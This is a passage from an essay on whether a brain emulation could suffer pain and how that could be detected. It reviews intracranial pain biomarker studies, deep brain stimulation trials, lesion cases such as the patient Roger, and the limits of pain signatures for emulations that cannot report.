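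| Missing input, such as an omitted spinothalamic tract | Central post-stroke pain or below-level pain after a spinal cord injury | The same omission in an emulation whose thalamic neurons cannot burst or adapt |
| Touch fibres attached to pain neurons | Allodynia from light touch | Nociceptors attached to touch neurons, or to nothing |

Lost inhibition and excess gain are the closest matches, because a wrong setting in an emulation can produce the same change as an injury. Missing input is a looser match, because an emulation with fixed settings could not develop the delayed pain that many patients have. Misrouted touch fibres would produce a signal like the one in allodynia, but the cause could differ, since patients can have allodynia without new connections.

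Errors that silence a pathway may be more common than errors that overexcite it. A signal from the hand passes through several stages on its way to the cortex, and a failure at any of them can stop it. Suppose there are four stages, and each has an independent 10% chance of blocking the signal. The chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If the first stage is overactive, its exaggerated signal has only about a 73% chance of getting through the other three.

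However, an error that silences one part of an emulation may cause problems in other parts. Silencing the dorsal horn, for example, would deprive the emulated thalamus of input, which could make its neurons fire abnormally if they are emulated in enough detail.

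## Which brain regions the suffering needs, and how it could be detected

An early emulation may copy only some regions of a brain. To judge whether it could suffer, modellers would need to know which regions make pain unpleasant. If the emulation could not speak, they would need another way to detect the suffering. The best evidence on both questions comes from patients with electrodes in their brains and patients who have lost parts of their brains.

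### Recording chronic pain from inside the brain

Most brain studies of pain apply heat to healthy volunteers for a few minutes. *First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers* (Shirvalkar, Prosky and colleagues, 2023) followed four people with chronic pain for 78 to 184 days, three with central post-stroke pain and one with phantom limb pain. Surgeons implanted electrodes in the anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers link to the unpleasantness of pain, and in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes and helps people evaluate rewards and punishments.

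Several times a day, each patient rated the pain from 0 to 10 while the implant recorded about 30 seconds of brain activity. The researchers measured the strength of the electrical rhythms in several frequency bands, then trained a model for each patient to predict from these measurements whether the pain was above or below that patient's median.

The table gives the results as AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen high-pain recording higher than a randomly chosen low-pain one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

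| Patient | Type of pain | Recordings with a rating | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Post-stroke | 89 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Phantom limb | 137 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Post-stroke | 234 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Post-stroke | 452 | 0.80 |

These figures are probably a little optimistic, because each comes from the best of several models that used different combinations of regions. But the signals seemed to last. When the researchers trained models on the first 70% of a patient's recordings and tested them on the rest, the AUC was close to 0.9 in three of the four patients.

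The models were much worse at predicting the exact rating. They explained at most a tenth of the variation in pain intensity, and some did worse than always guessing the patient's average.

The four patients' pain ratings averaged 7.8, so a "low" rating often still meant severe pain. The models learned to distinguish bad pain from worse pain in people who were hardly ever free of it. Nobody knows how they would classify activity from a brain that was not in pain, which is what a modeller would most want to find out.

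Signals from the orbitofrontal cortex on the side opposite the pain were enough to separate high from low pain in all four patients. Two patients also rated how unpleasant their pain was, and the anterior cingulate on that side was the best single region for predicting those ratings, with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.84. This fits the idea that the cingulate contributes to the unpleasantness of pain, but the evidence comes from only two patients.

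Activity in a brain region can track pain without producing it. Shirvalkar and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have detected something that accompanies pain, such as arousal or attention, though they argue that arousal may itself be a basic part of pain. Schwaller (2023), in *First Long-Term Brain Recordings in Chronic Pain Patients Yields "Biomarker"*, quotes the neuroimaging researcher Paul Geha, who thinks the signals are probably "some kind of downstream phenomenon" and that whatever drives the pain is elsewhere. *Stable insular spectral patterns underlie dynamic pain encoding in chronic neuropathic pain* reports that signals in the insula also carry information about chronic pain, based on six patients whose pain came from strokes and other causes.

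### Changing the activity

Stimulating a region is a better test of whether it matters, because researchers can see whether the pain changes. The San Francisco group did this in a second trial, *Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain* (Shirvalkar, Leriche and colleagues, 2025). They placed temporary electrodes in six patients with neuropathic pain that no treatment had relieved. Over ten days in hospital, they stimulated different sites and compared the effects with sham stimulation. Five patients had a worthwhile reduction in pain and received permanent implants. The implants were "closed-loop", meaning that the patient's own pain signals controlled when they stimulated.

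The researchers then compared this treatment with sham stimulation in a double-blind trial in which every patient received both. Lindell reports in *Experimental Brain Implant Gives Long-Term Relief from Chronic Pain* that pain fell by an average of 50% with real stimulation and rose with the sham. Step counts rose 18% with real stimulation, compared with 1% with the sham. The relief lasted up to three and a half years. Two patients had serious complications from surgery.

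These results are impressive for pain that responds so poorly to drugs. But only people who had already responded during the hospital stay received permanent implants, so the 50% does not apply to patients in general. The trial is also very small, and members of the same team still cited it as a preprint in July 2026, in *Human intracranial signal stability tracks anatomical accuracy after electrode reimplantation* (Leriche, Wozny and colleagues, 2026).

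All five patients in Leriche and colleagues' trial had permanent electrodes in the thalamus and the cingulate cortex, and three also had them in the caudate, a deep brain structure involved in movement and reward. Some of these electrodes were used only for recording. The sites where stimulation relieved pain in the hospital phase were spread across circuits connecting the cortex, these deeper structures and the thalamus, so the trial gives no sign that chronic pain can be switched off at a single site.

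An earlier trial at the Cleveland Clinic targeted only the affective component of pain. *Deep Brain Stimulation Shows Promise for Chronic Pain* (Van Zuidam, 2017) describes ten patients with long-standing post-stroke pain. Surgeons put electrodes into the ventral striatum, a region involved in emotion and motivation, and into the fibres beside it. Patients had three months of stimulation and three months of sham in random order, and neither significantly changed how much the pain disabled them. The trial therefore missed its main goal, an improvement of more than 50% in half the patients.

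Stimulation did improve two measures of depression and patients' ratings of the affective side of their pain. Patients may have still felt the pain but been less bothered by it. Alternatively, stimulation may have lifted their mood, since doctors already use the same target to treat severe depression, and being less depressed could lead people to describe any pain in milder terms. The trial cannot distinguish these explanations. The difference may not matter much to patients, but it matters for finding where suffering arises, because only the first explanation involves an effect specific to pain.

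Motzkin, Kanungo and colleagues (2023), in *Network targets for therapeutic brain stimulation*, note that stimulating the anterior cingulate has had similar effects. They suggest that both sites belong to one network for the affective component of pain. If so, a successful trial at either site shows that surgeons can influence the network from there, but the network might still produce suffering without that site.

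### A man without an insula

Studies of people with brain damage test more directly whether a region is necessary. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a 55-year-old man called Roger. A viral brain infection at age 28 had destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala, on both sides. He had severe amnesia, but his intelligence and language were normal. If these three regions produce the unpleasantness of pain, Roger should not have minded pain much.

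The researchers put his hand in circulating water at 0°C on four days and asked him to keep it there as long as he could. Before each test they put the same hand in warm water for comparison. A curtain hid the tank, and they did not tell him which temperature to expect. In two of the cold tests he rated how intense the pain was, and in the other two he rated how unpleasant it was.

Roger clearly found the cold water very unpleasant. His ratings reached the maximum of 10 in three tests and 8.7 in the fourth. He cried out, his heart rate rose, and an expert who watched silent videos without knowing the water temperature saw pain in his face only during the cold tests. He pulled his hand out after 87 seconds on average, while 29 healthy men lasted 185 seconds. Those men were much younger, with an average age of 29, so the comparison does not prove that Roger was unusually sensitive.

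Feinstein and colleagues concluded that the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala are not necessary for the suffering in pain. They suggested that these regions help to regulate pain, which would explain why Roger's reactions seemed excessive. Their conclusion is stronger than one based on damage to a single region, because Roger had lost all three and none of them could have compensated for the others. If either of two regions can make pain unpleasant, losing only one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary.

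Roger's suffering could have depended on regions he still had, including his thalamus, his brainstem, the primary somatosensory cortex on both sides and the second somatosensory cortex on the left. The researchers could not tell which of these mattered, because he moved too much during painful brain scans. His brain had also had 27 years to reorganize. An emulation built today without an insula would have had no such time, and one with fixed connections could never reorganize. Roger's case shows that a brain can suffer without the regions he lost, but it may not show whether a brain could suffer immediately after losing them.

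Roger's pain was also brief and came from cold water on a healthy hand. Central pain might depend on the insula or cingulate in ways this test would not reveal. However, a stroke in the posterior insula can itself cause central pain, so at least that part of the insula does not have to be intact.

### When pain matters less

Some patients seem to feel pain without minding it, as in pain asymbolia. All six of Berthier's patients with this condition had insula damage, but another patient, Roger, had lost nearly all of his insula and did not have asymbolia, so losing the insula is not enough to cause it.

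Feinstein and colleagues give several reasons to be cautious about the earlier cases. Berthier's team tested the patients soon after their strokes, and the damage often extended beyond the insula into neighbouring areas, including the second somatosensory cortex. No later study has reproduced the finding after damage to the insula. The condition may depend on those neighbouring areas, or it may be a temporary effect of a recent stroke.

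Surgeons have tried to produce a similar separation. In a cingulotomy, they destroy a small part of the anterior cingulate cortex on both sides to relieve pain that nothing else has helped. Patients in the early operations often said they still felt the pain but were less distressed by it. Feinstein and colleagues point out that these studies had poor controls and measured success mainly by whether patients could stop taking opioids without withdrawal symptoms.

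In a more recent study, most patients reported a mild improvement a year after a cingulotomy. They dwelt on their pain less, but most still had significant pain. Two other studies tested patients with painful heat, and in both the heat felt more intense and more unpleasant after the operation than before. The operation may therefore reduce how much people worry about a lasting pain without making new pain less unpleasant.

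Evidence about the amygdala is just as mixed. *Amygdala Plasticity and Pain* describes H.M., who did not find even the strongest heat in a test painful after surgeons removed both his amygdalae and nearby tissue to treat epilepsy. The review attributes this to the loss of the amygdala and says his nociceptive system was intact, but Feinstein and colleagues think nerve damage in his limbs may have dulled his sense of heat. Roger's case makes their explanation more plausible, because he had no amygdala and still felt a great deal of pain.

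Omitting the insula, the cingulate or the amygdala from an emulation would not reliably prevent suffering, and could make pain worse if these regions normally restrain it. This is an inference from patients whose brains otherwise worked. These cases don't show whether an emulation of only, say, the thalamus and somatosensory cortex could suffer, because the patients were all conscious and nobody knows how much of a brain consciousness requires.

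### Why reports come first

All the measures described so far depend on what people say about their pain. Shirvalkar's models learned to predict patients' ratings. Doctors judged the stimulation trials by asking patients how they felt. Changes in Roger's face and heart rate are evidence of pain because, in other people, such changes usually accompany pain that they report.

A brain signal can be more convenient than a patient's report of pain, and it may be more consistent from day to day. But researchers have to check its accuracy against such reports, so they cannot easily show that the signal is right and the patient is wrong.

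The "pain matrix" shows how misleading a signal can be without this check. Many researchers treated joint activity in the insula, cingulate, thalamus and somatosensory cortex as a sign of pain, because it appears when people are in pain and increases when the pain is worse. But in 2016 Salomons and colleagues found the same pattern in people born unable to feel pain. *Brain activity associated with pain in inherited erythromelalgia*, a study of a disorder that causes attacks of burning pain, notes that other attention-grabbing stimuli can also produce it. A hot probe on the skin is usually the most noticeable thing that happens during a brain scan, so much of the pattern may reflect how noticeable the probe is.

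Even a signal that predicts pain accurately may have little to do with producing it. According to the same study, activity in the visual cortex, which receives no direct nociceptive input, can be enough to predict acute pain.

### Emulations that cannot report

An emulation might be unable to report pain because its makers left out the regions for speech or gave it no output. They could still look for indirect evidence by comparing its activity with that of the brain it copies, giving it simulated treatments, or checking for patterns of activity that accompany pain in patients. Nobody has tried any of these methods on an emulation, and all three assume that an emulation can feel pain.

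**Comparison with the source brain.** If surgeons had recorded from the original person's brain, modellers could check whether the emulation's activity matched those recordings. Data from Leriche and colleagues suggest that this could work, because brain rhythms are fairly stable within a person. Surgeons implanted permanent electrodes an average of about six weeks after removing temporary ones, and at all 17 sites the frequency of the strongest rhythm differed by less than 1 cycle per second between the two sets.

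The rhythms differed far more between people. The strongest rhythm in the right thalamus was at about 6 cycles per second in one patient and 21 in another. Modellers would therefore need recordings from the person being emulated, since an average of other people's brains would be a poor standard. They would also have to measure at the same place. The electrode positions in the two operations were about 2 millimetres apart on average, and the activity differed more where the gap was larger.

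A match between an emulation and its source would be reassuring only if the original person was not in pain, because a perfect copy of a patient with thalamic pain would also match. Even then, the emulation could have a fault at a site that wasn't recorded. A mismatch might have nothing to do with pain, since an emulation without a body would probably differ from its source in many harmless ways.

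Modellers could stimulate the emulation at the site where this relieved the original patient's pain, or silence its sensory nerves, and see whether the activity suspected of indicating pain stopped. Unlike doctors, they could start two copies from the same saved state and treat only one, so any difference between the copies would come from the treatment. However, both copies might be in pain during the test.

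This test could mislead because the activity might stop while the pain continued. Shirvalkar told Schwaller that nobody yet knows whether changing the signals his group found would relieve the pain. If the pain causes the signals, as Geha suspects, suppressing the signals would not stop the pain. A simulated anaesthetic would have a different problem, since it would quieten most of the emulated brain whether or not there had been pain.

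In the Cleveland trial, stimulation changed the patients' feelings about their pain but not their disability. The researchers knew this only because they had asked about both. Modellers who saw a partial change in an emulation's activity would have to guess which of the two it reflected.

**Recorded signatures.** Modellers could also apply a model like Shirvalkar's to the emulation's activity. They would have to train it on recordings of the original person's chronic pain, because the most useful signals varied between patients and chronic pain can differ from evoked pain in its signals. When Shirvalkar and colleagues applied painful heat, they could predict the ratings in only two of the four patients. A model trained on a patient's chronic pain worked for the heat only in the person with phantom limb pain, who had no brain lesion. *A Deep Brain Stimulation Trial Period for Treating Chronic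 Pain* (Shirvalkar, Sellers and colleagues, 2020) reports that brain scans show a similar difference between lasting and evoked pain. A signature of pain from burns or pinpricks might therefore miss central pain completely.

A wrong setting in the emulation could also make the model misclassify pain. In one of Shirvalkar's patients, the slowest rhythms in the orbitofrontal cortex were weaker when pain was high. Suppose a model learned to classify a strength below 10 units as high pain, and the patient's usual values were 12 on good days and 8 on bad days. If an unrelated error reduced all the emulation's activity by 30%, a good day would measure 8.4 and the model would classify it as high pain. If an error raised all activity by 50%, a bad day would measure 12 and the model would classify it as low pain.

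Modellers could reduce this risk by first checking whether the signature agrees with the reports of a fuller emulation that can describe its state, and only then using it on a partial one. But those reports would be weak evidence of feeling, and the two emulations might not contain the same errors.
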